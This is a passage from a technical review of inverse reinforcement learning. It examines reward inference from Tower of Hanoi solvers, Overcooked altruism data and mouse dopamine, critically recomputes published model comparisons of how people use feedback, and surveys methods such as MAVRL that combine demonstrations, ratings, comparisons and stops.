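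It also helps to estimate quantities that are the same for every reward that fits the behaviour, because, as van der Laan and colleagues point out, these don't require an arbitrary convention. The average reward in the target triangle minus the average in the wrong one is a good candidate, because a constant added to the reward in every state cancels out. Van der Laan and colleagues also warn that a wrong model of the reward can bias the estimates and make the statistical inference invalid. Error bars would show how much the maps depend on which people took part, but not whether everyone wanted the same thing and some were worse at getting it.

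### Separating skill from reward

An experimenter could change people's motivation and their skill independently. Research on mice has already varied motivation, though not skill. Zhu and colleagues compared thirsty mice (200 trajectories) with other mice (207) that explored the same labyrinth, so differences in their inferred rewards can plausibly reflect thirst.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the experimenter could pay a randomly chosen half of the participants a bonus for passing through an otherwise unimportant state, such as 1111. Half of each group would also get a lesson in solving the puzzle. If the method measures reward, the map should change with the bonus and stay much the same with the lesson. An equally large change with the lesson would mean that the method is measuring skill.

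Such data could also be used to correct for people's mistakes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a program on examples of behaviour with known rewards to infer rewards from new behaviour with similar flaws. The puzzle suits this approach because the experimenter sets the goal, but the examples would have to come from people with the same kinds of difficulty as the new participants.

An experimenter could test whether people value a gateway for itself by closing it and allowing enough moves for the longer route. Someone who keeps going to the closed gateway after any habit has had time to fade may value it for itself.

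*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies this strategy in a simulated grid of 100 squares, where the experimenter can build walls. One square is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. Even the best reconstruction from a single maze had an error of more than 5, but adding mazes chosen for how much they would reveal was effective. It seems best to choose them one at a time. In experiments with random mazes, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that strategically choosing all the mazes in advance did worse than choosing them without a strategy.

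### Altruism in a kitchen game

Other studies have compared inferred rewards with something besides the behaviour used to infer them, with varying success. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) inferred how much two groups valued helping another player in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. The groups were 190 White and 110 Latino residents of the United States. In 60-second rounds, participants earned points by cooking onion soup. Their onions were close to the stove, while the other player had to walk further. Participants could help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the two kitchens, which took time. They did not know that the other player was a program.

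In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14 (p < 0.001). Oliveira and colleagues then cut the recordings of that round into 2,958 pieces, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it down. Of these, 476 ended at the bridge. They used a version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in which a neural network computes the reward from 18 numbers describing the game. On a scale where an onion in one's own pot is worth 1, the other player having an onion was worth 0.27 to the Latino group and 0.08 to the White group. This value was 1 when the network was trained only on the pieces that ended in sharing, and 0 when it was trained only on the rest.

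The inferred values agree with the sharing rates, but this is not independent confirmation because both come from the same round. Skill may also affect the sharing rates. A cook who shares one onion and delivers four soups scores 0.25, while a faster cook who shares one and delivers seven scores 0.14. The groups differed in gender and politics as well as ethnicity. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants, and the White group was politically more centrist.

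Oliveira and colleagues tested the inferred rewards in six new kitchen layouts and in a different game, in which a program decides whether to give money to a poorer program. In both settings, programs using the reward inferred from the Latino group were more generous than those using the White group's. No people took part in these tests, so they don't show how the two groups themselves would behave. Oliveira and colleagues suggest running the money game with people.

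In the second round of their experiment, participants played on the disadvantaged side, and a random half received help. Those who received help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. Inferring separate rewards for the two groups from the third round would also test whether the method detects a change that the experimenters caused.

### Water and dopamine

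Researchers can also test an inferred reward by using it in practice. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a model with 360 million parameters. The resulting recommendations improved overall route quality by 16–24%. This is good evidence that the inferred reward is useful, though it may not match what each traveller wants.

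In studies of thirsty mice, the experimenter knows which place is valuable and can check an inferred reward map against it. Wang and colleagues drew an ideal map of the labyrinth by hand, with a reward of 1 at the water port for mice seeking water and a uniform 0.3 for mice exploring. Their inferred maps matched it closely, although they relied on an earlier study to divide the recordings into water-seeking, homing and exploring. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, the policy inferred for the "water" intention leads from the entrance to the water port, and switches between intentions coincide with visits to the port and to the home area. The Tower of Hanoi allows the same kind of check because the experimenter knows the target of every attempt. A map fitted separately for each target should peak at that target.

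Brain recordings provide a measure of reward even when the animal's goal is unknown. In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023) filmed freely moving mice that had no task or explicit reward. As they filmed, they recorded dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward, in a brain region called the dorsolateral striatum. They divided the behaviour into short units such as grooming or sniffing. Dopamine influenced how often the mice used each unit and in what order, and a simple learning model that used dopamine as its reward could predict their choices.

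Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried the reverse, inferring the dopamine signal from the behaviour. They took 159 sequences from these recordings and treated the current unit as the state and the next unit as the move, giving ten states and ten moves. Dopamine varies from one occasion to the next even when a mouse makes the same move, so their method infers a distribution of rewards for each move instead of a single number. The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine, higher than with methods that infer a single number. Their method also matched the shapes of the dopamine distributions more closely than an older Bayesian method did. This second comparison is not fully independent, because Wu and colleagues chose a skewed family of distributions knowing that dopamine signals are skewed.

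A correlation of 0.3 between dopamine and inferred reward means that each accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other. Because rewards here are assigned to moves, many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and each could have a different correlation with dopamine. Wu and colleagues therefore do not claim to have found the one true reward function.

One of those reward functions is simply the logarithm of how often the mouse makes each move. Dopamine affects how often mice use each unit of behaviour, so these frequencies should also correlate with dopamine. There would be better evidence that inverse reinforcement learning reveals what the mice value if the rewards it infers correlated more strongly with dopamine than the frequencies do.

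## How learners combine feedback with their own values

The reward maps compare whole groups, so they do not show how a comment affects a solver's choices. A solver who reads "bad move −2" may disregard it, weigh it against their own opinion of the move, or rely on the program alone. Gupta and colleagues built four models of such possibilities and fitted them to the 200 training attempts of the group with numeric feedback.

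### Four models

In all four models, H(s,a) is the program's score for move a in state s, and k is a weight estimated from people's moves.

| Model | What the solver does | Free numbers with 81 states | Free numbers with 8 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback ignored | chooses by their own long-run values Q | 81 | 8 |
| Q + kH | adds the weighted score to the long-run value of the move | 82 | 9 |
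| r + kH | adds the weighted score to the immediate reward, then works out the long-run values | 82 | 9 |
| kH alone | uses the weighted score in place of their own values | 1 | 1 |

Even in the first model, feedback may have an indirect effect by changing the rewards behind Q. In the second, a good move scores +2 and a bad one −2, so

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} = Q(\text{good}) - Q(\text{bad}) + k\,[2-(-2)] = Q(\text{good}) - Q(\text{bad}) + 4k$$

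Suppose a solver is choosing between two moves and their own values favour the bad one by 1. Without feedback, they make the good move 27% of the time. If k is 0.5, feedback adds 2 to the log-odds of the good move, which raises this to 73%.

The two sums come from research on programs that learn from people. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) distinguishes four stages at which advice can enter a learner: the reward, the value, the policy or the decision. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) tested r + kH, Q + kH and a version that adds kH only at the moment of choosing, using a program that learned to drive a car up a hill and to balance a pole. The version that affected only the choice did best, followed by Q + kH and then r + kH. Changing the choice has a different effect from changing the value because such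 a program keeps updating its values from experience.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzle analysis cannot distinguish a solver who has revised their opinion of a move from one who merely leans towards the program's opinion while choosing. Nothing in the analysis is updated from one move to the next, so both solvers have the same choice probabilities.

### The published fits

The scores depend on the target, and there are 54 possible targets, so Gupta and colleagues divided each of T2 and T3 into three smaller triangles and sorted the attempts into six groups by where the target was. Within a group, they treated the top corner of the small triangle as the target for every attempt and cut each trajectory at the point where it first entered that triangle. They fitted the models with an L1 penalty, as they had for the reward maps.

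A model with more free numbers can fit the same data more closely, so a fair comparison has to charge for them. Two common criteria do this:

$$\text{AIC} = 2p - 2\ln L, \qquad \text{BIC} = p\ln n - 2\ln L$$

Here p is the number of free parameters, L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, and n is the number of observations. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how well a model would predict new data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the values its parameters might have. Lower values are better for both. BIC penalizes each parameter more than AIC does when there are at least eight observations.

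The tables give AIC first and BIC second, both divided by the number of trajectories in the group. This is the version with a reward weight for each of the 81 states:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Group 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Trajectories) | 41 | 34 | 27 | 31 | 32 | 35 |
| Feedback ignored | 23.65 / 27.03 | 27.76 / 31.40 | 30.84 / 34.73 | 21.65 / 25.40 | 27.69 / 31.40 | 30.42 / 34.02 |
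| Q + kH | 23.02 / 26.45 | 22.70 / 26.38 | 26.94 / 30.87 | 20.68 / 24.47 | 23.49 / 27.25 | 26.56 / 30.21 |
| r + kH | 23.70 / 27.12 | 27.82 / 31.50 | 30.52 / 34.46 | 21.72 / 25.51 | 27.76 / 31.51 | 30.47 / 34.12 |
| kH alone | 22.89 / 22.93 | 24.66 / 24.70 | 28.49 / 28.54 | 22.16 / 22.20 | 24.30 / 24.34 | 27.62 / 27.66 |

And this is the version in which only eight states can have a reward:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Group 6 |
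|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback ignored | 31.84 / 32.18 | 41.72 / 42.08 | 44.04 / 44.43 | 30.49 / 30.86 | 42.78 / 43.15 | 43.53 / 43.89 |
| Q + kH | 22.54 / 22.92 | 24.03 / 24.43 | 27.74 / 28.17 | 21.26 / 21.68 | 23.62 / 24.03 | 27.25 / 27.65 |
| r + kH | 31.89 / 32.27 | 41.77 / 42.18 | 44.12 / 44.55 | 30.56 / 30.97 | 42.84 / 43.26 | 43.59 / 43.99 |
| kH alone | 22.92 / 22.96 | 24.76 / 24.80 | 28.43 / 28.48 | 22.20 / 22.25 | 24.41 / 24.45 | 27.57 / 27.62 |

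With 81 weights, AIC favours Q + kH in five of the six groups, while BIC favours kH alone in all six. Gupta and colleagues trust the eight-state version more because they consider rewards in only a few states more realistic. They write that Q + kH is consistently the best model in that version on both criteria, although their table shows a slightly lower BIC for kH alone in group 6 (27.62, compared with 27.65 for Q + kH). They conclude that people tend to take feedback as a sign of how effective their moves are in the long term.

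They also find a little support for kH alone, and suggest that some people may have pursued only good comments and could struggle once the comments stop. But every fit combines many people's attempts, so it can't show whether such people exist.

The criteria rank the models but don't show whether any of them is good. In the eight-state version, the log-likelihood of Q + kH works out at about −11.9 per trajectory. If the shortened trajectories had 15 moves on average, the model gave a typical observed move a probability of about 0.45, compared with 0.33 for a random choice among three moves.

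### A baseline that cannot want the target

In the eight-state table, adding kH to Q raises the log-likelihood, summed over the six groups, by about 1,450. With 81 weights, the rise is only about 310.

The likely reason is that none of the six designated targets (1112, 0022, 2202, 2221, 1101 and 0011) is among the eight states that can have a reward. The model without feedback therefore cannot represent a solver who only wants to reach the target. H is computed from the target, so including it gives the model information about each solver's goal. This information may account for much of the apparent effect of feedback in this table.

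The baseline may even be worse than guessing. Its log-likelihood is about −19.1 per trajectory, and random choices among three moves would score that low only if the trajectories averaged more than 17 moves. An average that high is hard to believe, because the move limit for a randomly drawn target averages about 19, participants solved 91.5% of these puzzles, and each trajectory stops on entering the target's small triangle.

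The 81-state version is a fairer comparison because any target can have a reward in it. Q + kH still fits clearly better than the model without feedback, so some aspect of people's moves follows the scores more closely than the fitted rewards do, though the feedback isn't necessarily the reason.

### Counting moves instead of trajectories

The published BIC values use the number of trajectories as the number of observations, but the likelihood is a product over moves, each of which is a separate choice.

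Lorah and Womack (2019), in *Value of sample size for computation of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC)*, studied this problem for data in groups, such as pupils in schools. They simulated 1,600 combinations of group size, effect size and similarity within groups, with 200 datasets for each. For effects that vary between individuals in the same group, BIC falsely detected an effect 7.1% of the time when n was the number of groups and 1.4% of the time when n was the number of individuals. They recommend using the number of individuals for such effects and the number of groups for effects that vary only between groups. Their models were linear regressions, but the analogy to trajectories is close. States and scores change from move to move within a trajectory, which suggests using the number of moves as n.

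That number is not published, but it has a lower limit. No trajectory can enter T2 or T3 before move 8, and a failed attempt lasts at least 12 moves, so every trajectory has at least eight. In the eight-state version, Q + kH has eight more free numbers than kH alone, and its lead in total BIC is

$$2\,[\ln L_{Q+kH} - \ln L_{kH}] - 8\ln n$$

The likelihoods follow from the published AIC values:

| Group | Lead of Q + kH, counting trajectories | Number of observations at which the lead vanishes | Fewest possible moves | Lead with that many moves |
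|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 52 | 328 | −14.8 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 164 | 272 | −4.0 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 76 | 216 | −8.4 |
| 4 | 17.7 | 282 | 248 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 174 | 256 | −3.1 |
| 6 | −1.2 | 30 | 280 | −17.9 |

So kH alone wins in at least five groups, and probably wins narrowly in group 4 too. If k is 0, the model chooses at random among at most three moves, and the fitted k cannot fit the data worse than that. The published fit for group 4 is so poor that the data must include at least 313 moves, which turns the lead of 1.0 into a deficit of 0.8.

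A difference of that size means little. Lorah and Womack quote guidelines that treat a BIC difference below 2 as weak evidence and one above 10 as very strong. The published figures also contain some noise. The model with kH alone has no reward weights, so its values should be identical in both tables, but its two AIC values for group 5 differ by 0.11 per trajectory, or 3.5 in total.

The recomputation has weaknesses too. Moves by the same person are not independent, and if they carried only as much information as 100 independent choices, each model would have the better score in three groups. The L1 penalty can also set some of the eight weights to exactly zero. If it removed four and only the remaining weights counted as free parameters, Q + kH would again have the better score in all six groups, at least when computed with the smallest possible numbers of moves. AIC, which does not depend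 on the number of observations, favours Q + kH in all six groups.

BIC therefore can't show whether people used their own values when choosing, which is the only difference between these two models. In both, the score acts as a long-run value, so the claim about how people *interpret* feedback depends on the failure of r + kH.

### Why praise as reward leaves no trace

In the eight-state version, adding kH to the reward barely improves the fit. One should expect this even if people did treat the comments as rewards.

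If sideways moves score 0 and γ is 1, adding k times the score to the reward is potential-based shaping with a potential of −2kd, where d is the distance to the target. Soft-optimal behaviour and the likelihood therefore don't depend on k, so solvers who like praise, dislike it or ignore it all make the same choices.

If k has no effect, r + kH has the same likelihood as the model without feedback and one more free parameter, so its AIC is higher by exactly 2. Dividing by the number of trajectories gives predicted differences of 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06 for the six groups. The differences in the published table are 0.05, 0.05, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.06, which match the predictions within rounding.

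When γ is below 1, k times the score is shaping plus a remainder:

$$2k\,[d(s)-d(s')] = \underbrace{2k\,[d(s)-\gamma\, d(s')]}_{\text{shaping}} - 2k(1-\gamma)\,d(s')$$

The remainder depends only on the state the solver moves to, so a model with 81 free weights can reproduce it without any feedback. The 81-weight version of the test therefore cannot estimate k at any γ, except through the L1 penalty, which may favour a single k over many small weights. This could be why r + kH improved the fit somewhat in group 3. With only eight weights, the remainder could matter, but the fit did not improve. This suggests that the remainder was small, although Gupta and colleagues do not report the γ they used.

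So the poor result for r + kH is not evidence against people treating feedback as a reward. A simulation would have revealed the problem. If simulated solvers added kH to their rewards and all four models were fitted to their moves, the model that ignores feedback would seem correct.

The r + kH model also does not match its description. Gupta and colleagues say it represents people who take feedback as a measure of *myopic*, or short-term, effectiveness, but its equations add up all the scores a solver will receive in future, so it represents someone who plans ahead to earn praise. A solver who knows what each move is worth to them in the long run, would also enjoy another +2 on the next move, and gives no thought to later comments would choose by Q + kH. The winning model, Q + kH, therefore fits a short-sighted liking for points just as well as a belief that the program judges long-run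 value. This is a serious possibility here because every good move did earn two points.

### Skill that looks like obedience

More seriously, the models can mistake a solver's skill for use of the feedback. The program computes H from the optimal solution, so H is positive for moves that a skilled solver would make anyway. Suppose a solver has never looked at the comments but knows the puzzle fairly well. In a state with one good move and two bad ones, the solver chooses the good one 80% of the time and each bad one 10% of the time, so the odds of the good move over either bad one are 8 to 1. Fitting kH alone gives 4k = ln 8, so k = 0.52, and the solver appears to be guided by the feedback.

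Research on advice can also confuse using advice with learning independently. *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* lists three reasons why people may act in line with repeated advice. They may have found out for themselves that the option is good, they may have had good experience with the adviser, or they may give weight to following advice in general. Only the last two involve using the advice.

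With 81 weights, Q can absorb some of the solver's skill, but discounting limits how much, so k does not measure the feedback alone. If the target is worth 10, γ is 0.9 and we ignore the softening of values, a step forward is worth 1.71 more than a step back when the solver is one move from the target, but only 0.54 more at twelve moves. The term kH contributes the same 4k at every distance, so it suits a solver who is equally reliable throughout. The program can compensate by adding rewards along the route, but each one increases the L1 penalty.

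The timing of the feedback is also a problem. The program commented on a move only after the participant had made it, but Q + kH and kH alone require a score for every legal move beforehand. TAMER can provide these scores because its learned estimate of the trainer's feedback also covers untried moves. Knox and Stone use such an estimate, whereas Gupta and colleagues use the true scores, as if participants already knew them on the first move of the first attempt.

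An efficient solver never returns to a state within an attempt, and so cannot apply a comment to the same choice again before the target changes. Comments from earlier attempts help only partly, because the target was different. For example, moving the smallest disk to peg 1 at the start is right for a target in T2 but wrong for one in T3. On efficient routes, a positive k must therefore reflect skill or a general lesson drawn from other comments.

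A better model would assume that each participant starts with no knowledge of H and updates an estimate of it after each comment. It would also have to specify how people generalise what they learn to new states and targets, which is probably the most interesting part.

A much simpler check, which needs no new data, is to fit the same models to the group without feedback, using the scores that the program would have given. These participants never saw a score, so any k above zero measures skill. They solved 58% of their puzzles, so their k is probably above zero. Suppose they favoured good moves over bad ones by 3 to 1, and the feedback group by 8 to 1. With kH alone, the values of k would be 0.27 and 0.52. Feedback could account for at most the difference of 0.25, which would include any skill people had gained from practising with comments.

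A more direct test is to look at what solvers do when they take back a bad move and face the same choice again. Those in the feedback group have just seen a comment on exactly that choice. If they avoid repeating the move more often than people without feedback in the same situation, they are using the comment. But undoing a move is itself a reaction to the comment, so the people who return to a state may differ between the groups.

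### Experiments that separate the mechanisms

Research on imitation has gone further in separating a temporary influence on choice from a lasting change in value. In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020), participants chose repeatedly between two symbols that won or lost a point with different probabilities. Between their own choices, they saw what another player chose, but not whether that player won. They believed the other player was a fellow participant, but it was a computer that picked the better symbol either 80% or 20% of the time.

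Najar and colleagues compared three accounts of imitation with a model that learns only from its own wins and losses:

- *Decision biasing*: the observed choice makes the participant more likely to copy it next time, but leaves their values alone.
- *Model-based imitation*: the participant infers the other player's values, a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning, and lets them influence the choice.
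- *Value shaping*: the participant raises their own value of the chosen symbol, as if it had paid out.

The third follows the rule

$$Q(d) \leftarrow Q(d) + \alpha_i\,[1 - Q(d)]$$

where d is the symbol the other player chose and α_i sets the strength of imitation.

Earlier experiments strictly alternated one observed choice with one of the participant's own, so they could not show how long a demonstration's influence lasts. Here, participants could observe several choices in a row or make several of their own, which made it possible to test whether demonstrations add up and whether their effect lasts beyond the next choice. Value shaping could reproduce how long the effect lasted. Decision biasing could be modified to make demonstrations add up, but no version of it could reproduce the effect's duration.

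It was also the best model overall in the first experiment (24 people) and the second (44) when the other player was skilled. When the other player was unskilled, the model without imitation did best. In the third dataset, from an earlier study with 302 people, value shaping was the best model for an estimated 53% of participants.

Najar and colleagues fitted each person separately, so they could estimate how common each strategy was. Before applying their models to people, they simulated data from each model and confirmed that their procedure identified the one that had generated the data. They chose AIC to compare models because it passed this check. The puzzle analysis lacks both safeguards, the separate fits and the simulation check.

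In this task, though, each choice is independent of the others, and the researchers point out that adding to a reward, to a value or to the probability of a choice then has the same effect. They call for multi-step experiments to distinguish these. The Tower of Hanoi is a multi-step task, but scores of +2 and −2 for changes in distance happen to hide the difference.

Raising every score by 2, so that a good move gets +4, a sideways move +2 and a bad move 0, would show whether solvers choose by Q + kH or add the scores to their rewards. Solvers who choose by Q + kH would behave the same, because all moves in a state gain equally. Solvers who add up rewards would gain from extra moves and so have a reason to delay the end. The test works only if an extra move gains more points than it loses, and in the original experiment each extra move lost ten points.

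A lasting change in how much people value something doesn't show that they value it for itself. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2025) distinguishes ends, which people value for themselves, from means, which they value for what they lead to. A participant who copies a skilled player may have learned only that the symbol leads to reward. Rigoli describes an experiment that separates ends from means in rats. The rats learned that a light signalled food, and the researchers then made the food unattractive by pairing it with sickness. The rats still pressed a lever to see the light, so they had come to value it independently of the food.

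To separate the effects of points and information in the puzzle, one group could receive accurate comments but no points, and another could receive points for randomly chosen moves, with comments that contain no information about the route. If the first group improves as much as people who receive both, the points are unnecessary. People seem to expect something similar of punishment. In *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, participants thought that a harmless punishment with a clear message would work as well as a harmful one. However, they were predicting how others would react, and a solver who loses two points may react differently.

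## Inferring one reward from demonstrations and ratings together

People who cannot solve the Tower of Hanoi can still tell a solved puzzle from an unsolved one. Their moves depend on both what they want and how well they play, but their ratings of finished attempts depend much less on skill. An analyst could therefore collect both kinds of data and look for one reward function that explains them together.

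### Feedback as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a general recipe. It treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, by someone who tends to pick the option with more reward but sometimes errs. The analyst has to specify which options the person had and which trajectory each option stands for. If option c stands for the trajectory ξ(c), then

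$$P(c\mid r)=\frac{e^{\beta\, r(\xi(c))}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta\, r(\xi(c'))}}$$

where r(ξ) is the total reward of a trajectory and β measures how consistently the person chooses. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories on show. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have taken, and with β = 1 the formula becomes the maximum-entropy one. Someone who switches off a robot chooses between the trajectory it was about to complete and one in which it stays where it is. "Good" stands for the trajectory the person has just seen, and "bad" for the one they had expected. This fits the finding of MacGlashan and colleagues that people judge a virtual dog's step partly by how the dog behaved before.

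If the analyst is wrong about which options a person was choosing between, the inference goes wrong. For example, a walker who goes right without knowing that the left path exists has not shown a preference for the right path. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk for feedback that comes without an explicit list of options.

The recipe also assumes that, for a given reward, errors in one piece of feedback are independent of errors in another. The probabilities then multiply:

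$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid r)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i\mid r)$$

Each piece can have its own β, so that a careful judgement counts for more than a careless one. The analyst chooses the reward that maximises the whole product, or combines the product with a prior belief about rewards. Independence is a strong assumption when the same person supplies both the demonstrations and the ratings. Someone who has misunderstood the rules will make and rate moves with the same misunderstanding, which is then counted as two independent pieces of evidence.

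### A place that nobody reached

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, model demonstrations with the Boltzmann-rational planner, in which Q* is the long-run value of a move under the best policy:

$$P(\xi\mid r)=\prod_{(s,a)\in\xi}\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*(s,b)}}$$

For ratings on a scale from 1 to K, they assume that the rater perceives the total reward of a trajectory with some noise. Cut-points ψ₁ < ψ₂ < … divide the possible totals into K intervals, and the rater reports the interval into which the perceived total falls:

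$$P(y=k\mid \xi,r)=F\big(\psi_k-r(\xi)\big)-F\big(\psi_{k-1}-r(\xi)\big),\qquad F(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The lowest cut-point, ψ₀, is −∞ and the highest, ψ_K, is +∞. The intervals between cut-points can have different widths, so four stars need not mean twice as much as two.

Take again the fork at which eight people in ten go left, so that the left is worth ln 4 = 1.386 more than the right. A third path leads to a lake, but its gate is locked. The lake's reward appears nowhere in the likelihood of the demonstrations, and watching more walkers would not change that. (If the gate were open and nobody went through, this would be evidence against the lake.)

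Now suppose people watch films of walks and give each place one to three stars. They give the right-hand place one star half the time and three stars 12% of the time. If we fix its reward at 0, the cut-points must be 0 and 2. One person then gives the lake two stars. With g for the gap between left and right and x for the lake's reward, the likelihood of the ten walks and this rating is

$$\left(\frac{e^{g}}{1+e^{g}}\right)^{8}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{g}}\right)^{2}\times\big[F(2-x)-F(-x)\big]$$

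The walks determine g = 1.386. The rating makes x = 1 the best estimate, which puts the lake between the other two places. A single rating is weak evidence, with a standard error of about 1.6, but it makes a reward of 1 about eleven times as likely as a reward of 5. Ten two-star ratings would reduce the standard error to 0.5.

The analyst needs the ratings of the right-hand place. Without them, adding 5 to the lake's reward and to both cut-points would not change the probability of the lake's two stars.

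### One reward behind four types of feedback

MAVRL (Multi-Feedback Amortized Variational Reward Learning) applies the same principle to tasks with too many states for exact calculation. It combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. For stops, it assumes that a supervisor grows more likely to intervene as the losses from poor moves add up, with older losses counting less. Training repeats four steps:

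1. A neural network, the *reward encoder*, gives a mean and a variance for the reward of each state.
2. The program draws a reward for each state from these distributions.
3. It computes how probable each piece of feedback is under the drawn rewards. A second network estimates the long-run values that demonstrations and stops require.
4. It adjusts both networks to make the feedback more probable. Penalties keep the rewards near a standard normal distribution and the values consistent with the rewards.

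All four types of feedback train the same encoder. The analyst does not have to choose a weight for each type, but assuming a noise level has a similar effect, because feedback assumed to be less noisy has more influence on the estimate.

Baur and colleagues plotted the inferred rewards for a 10×10 grid with traps. Two demonstrations gave confident estimates along the demonstrated routes but left most of the grid uncertain. From 256 comparisons, the program learned about more of the grid, but it sometimes assigned high rewards to intermediate squares that trajectories often crossed. From 128 ratings, it found the goal but learned little about the surrounding squares. Stops showed which regions were bad but not where to go. The error with comparisons could also occur in the Tower of Hanoi, where a gateway can look rewarding merely because so many trajectories cross it.

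Baur and colleagues trained a policy on each inferred reward and computed its return under the true reward. They scaled this return so that a policy that moves at random scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. They also measured the *EPIC distance* between the inferred and the true reward. This distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards after both are put into a standard form that removes shaping. It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, positive scaling or a constant, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. The table gives the scaled return and then the EPIC distance, averaged over ten runs, for three grids, one with a cliff, one with sparse rewards and one with traps.

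| Feedback | Cliff | Sparse | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 80.4 / 0.651 | 95.0 / 0.456 | 46.5 / 0.708 |
| Comparisons | 59.2 / 0.614 | 80.0 / 0.445 | 78.3 / 0.627 |
| Ratings | 41.1 / 0.593 | 58.8 / 0.470 | 60.4 / 0.622 |
| Stops | 84.1 / 0.593 | 90.0 / 0.413 | 46.1 / 0.719 |
| Demonstrations and ratings | 99.7 / 0.588 | 94.1 / 0.520 | 82.0 / 0.609 |
| Comparisons and ratings | 91.9 / 0.553 | 82.3 / 0.380 | 90.0 / 0.585 |
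| All four | 100.0 / 0.481 | 100.0 / 0.383 | 95.3 / 0.520 |

On three control tasks, the full set scored 97.9 for swinging up a double pendulum, 100 for balancing a pole and 93.5 for landing a spacecraft. Demonstrations alone did better on the landing task, scoring 115.7.

The returns are more impressive than the distances. On the cliff grid, the full set leads to a perfect return of 100, but the distance of 0.481 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.54 with the true reward. The inferred reward is good enough for a program that has to cross the grid, but it shows much less about what a person values than the perfect score suggests.

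The full set also contained far more feedback. On the grids it had 385 items, while the program that learned only from demonstrations had one. In a second comparison, Baur and colleagues gave every combination the same total of 64 items on the grids. The full set then scored 61.9, 52.9 and 46.3. Demonstrations with ratings did best on the first two grids (99.1 and 88.2), and comparisons with ratings did best on the third (75.5). With a fixed budget, a well-chosen pair of feedback types can therefore work better than the full set. Some of the variation in scores is hard to explain. Demonstrations alone scored 80.4 and 95.0 on the first two grids in the main test, but 45.4 and 60.7 in the second, although the program had a larger budget for demonstrations in the second test.

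### When one source is wrong

Baur and colleagues then corrupted one type of feedback at a time without adjusting the model. For instance, they generated nearly random demonstrations while the program still assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator. The table shows what percentage of the original return remained on the cliff, sparse and trap grids.

| Corrupted feedback | Program that learns only from it | Program that learns from all four |
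|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 79 / 25 / 55 | 90 / 90 / 96 |
| Ratings | 72 / 51 / 59 | 100 / 100 / 105 |
| Stops | 35 / 22 / 100 | 100 / 90 / 105 |
| Demonstrations | 19 / 10 / 93 | 38 / 50 / 77 |
| All four | – | 43 / 50 / 56 |

The full set keeps at least 90% of its performance unless the demonstrations are corrupted. When they are, it keeps 38%, 50% and 77% on the first, second and third grids. Each percentage is based on ten runs and so is imprecise, but the pattern is the same on all three grids.

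The assumed noise level probably explains why demonstrations do so much damage. With β = 10, a move that loses one unit of long-run value is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times less likely than the best move. The program therefore treats a random demonstration as very strong evidence for a reward under which those moves were right, and a few dozen mild ratings cannot outweigh it.

An analyst studying beginners at the Tower of Hanoi is in the same position, because the beginners' moves are the least reliable part of the data. Adding ratings would not solve the problem if the analyst still assumed the moves were skilled. The analyst must also infer how noisy the demonstrations are, which Baur and colleagues say their framework allows.

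### Other ways to combine feedback

An alternative is to infer a separate reward from each type of feedback and average the results. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tried this with six types, including corrections and descriptions of situations. In one simulated running task, the average did as well as the best single type, but in another it did no better than the typical single type. Baur and colleagues also tested averaging, which scored 54.9 on the cliff grid and 47.3 on the trap grid, compared with 100.0 and 95.3 for joint inference.

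Averaging is basically flawed because behaviour and judgements do not determine the scale of a reward. If one program infers rewards of 1 and 0 for two states, and another infers 0 and 10, the average is much higher for the second state only because the second program used larger numbers.

Metz and colleagues also found little relation between how closely an inferred reward correlated with the true one and how well a program trained on it performed. In one task, programs performed at close to expert level even though their rewards correlated poorly with the true reward. This is further evidence that good performance is a poor test of whether the inferred reward is right.

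In *Iterative Cost Learning from Different Types of Human Feedback*, Arenz and Neumann directly extended maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Their method maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, subject to the condition that no trajectory gets less total reward than one rated with fewer stars. On a grid of 64 squares, adding many ratings or comparisons to two demonstrations greatly improved the results. Of 10,000 comparisons between random trajectories, only about 60 affected the solution.

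Strict conditions suit simulated raters better than people. If someone prefers A to B nine times and B to A once, the conditions force A and B to have equal rewards, whereas fitting a likelihood would make A's reward higher by ln 9.

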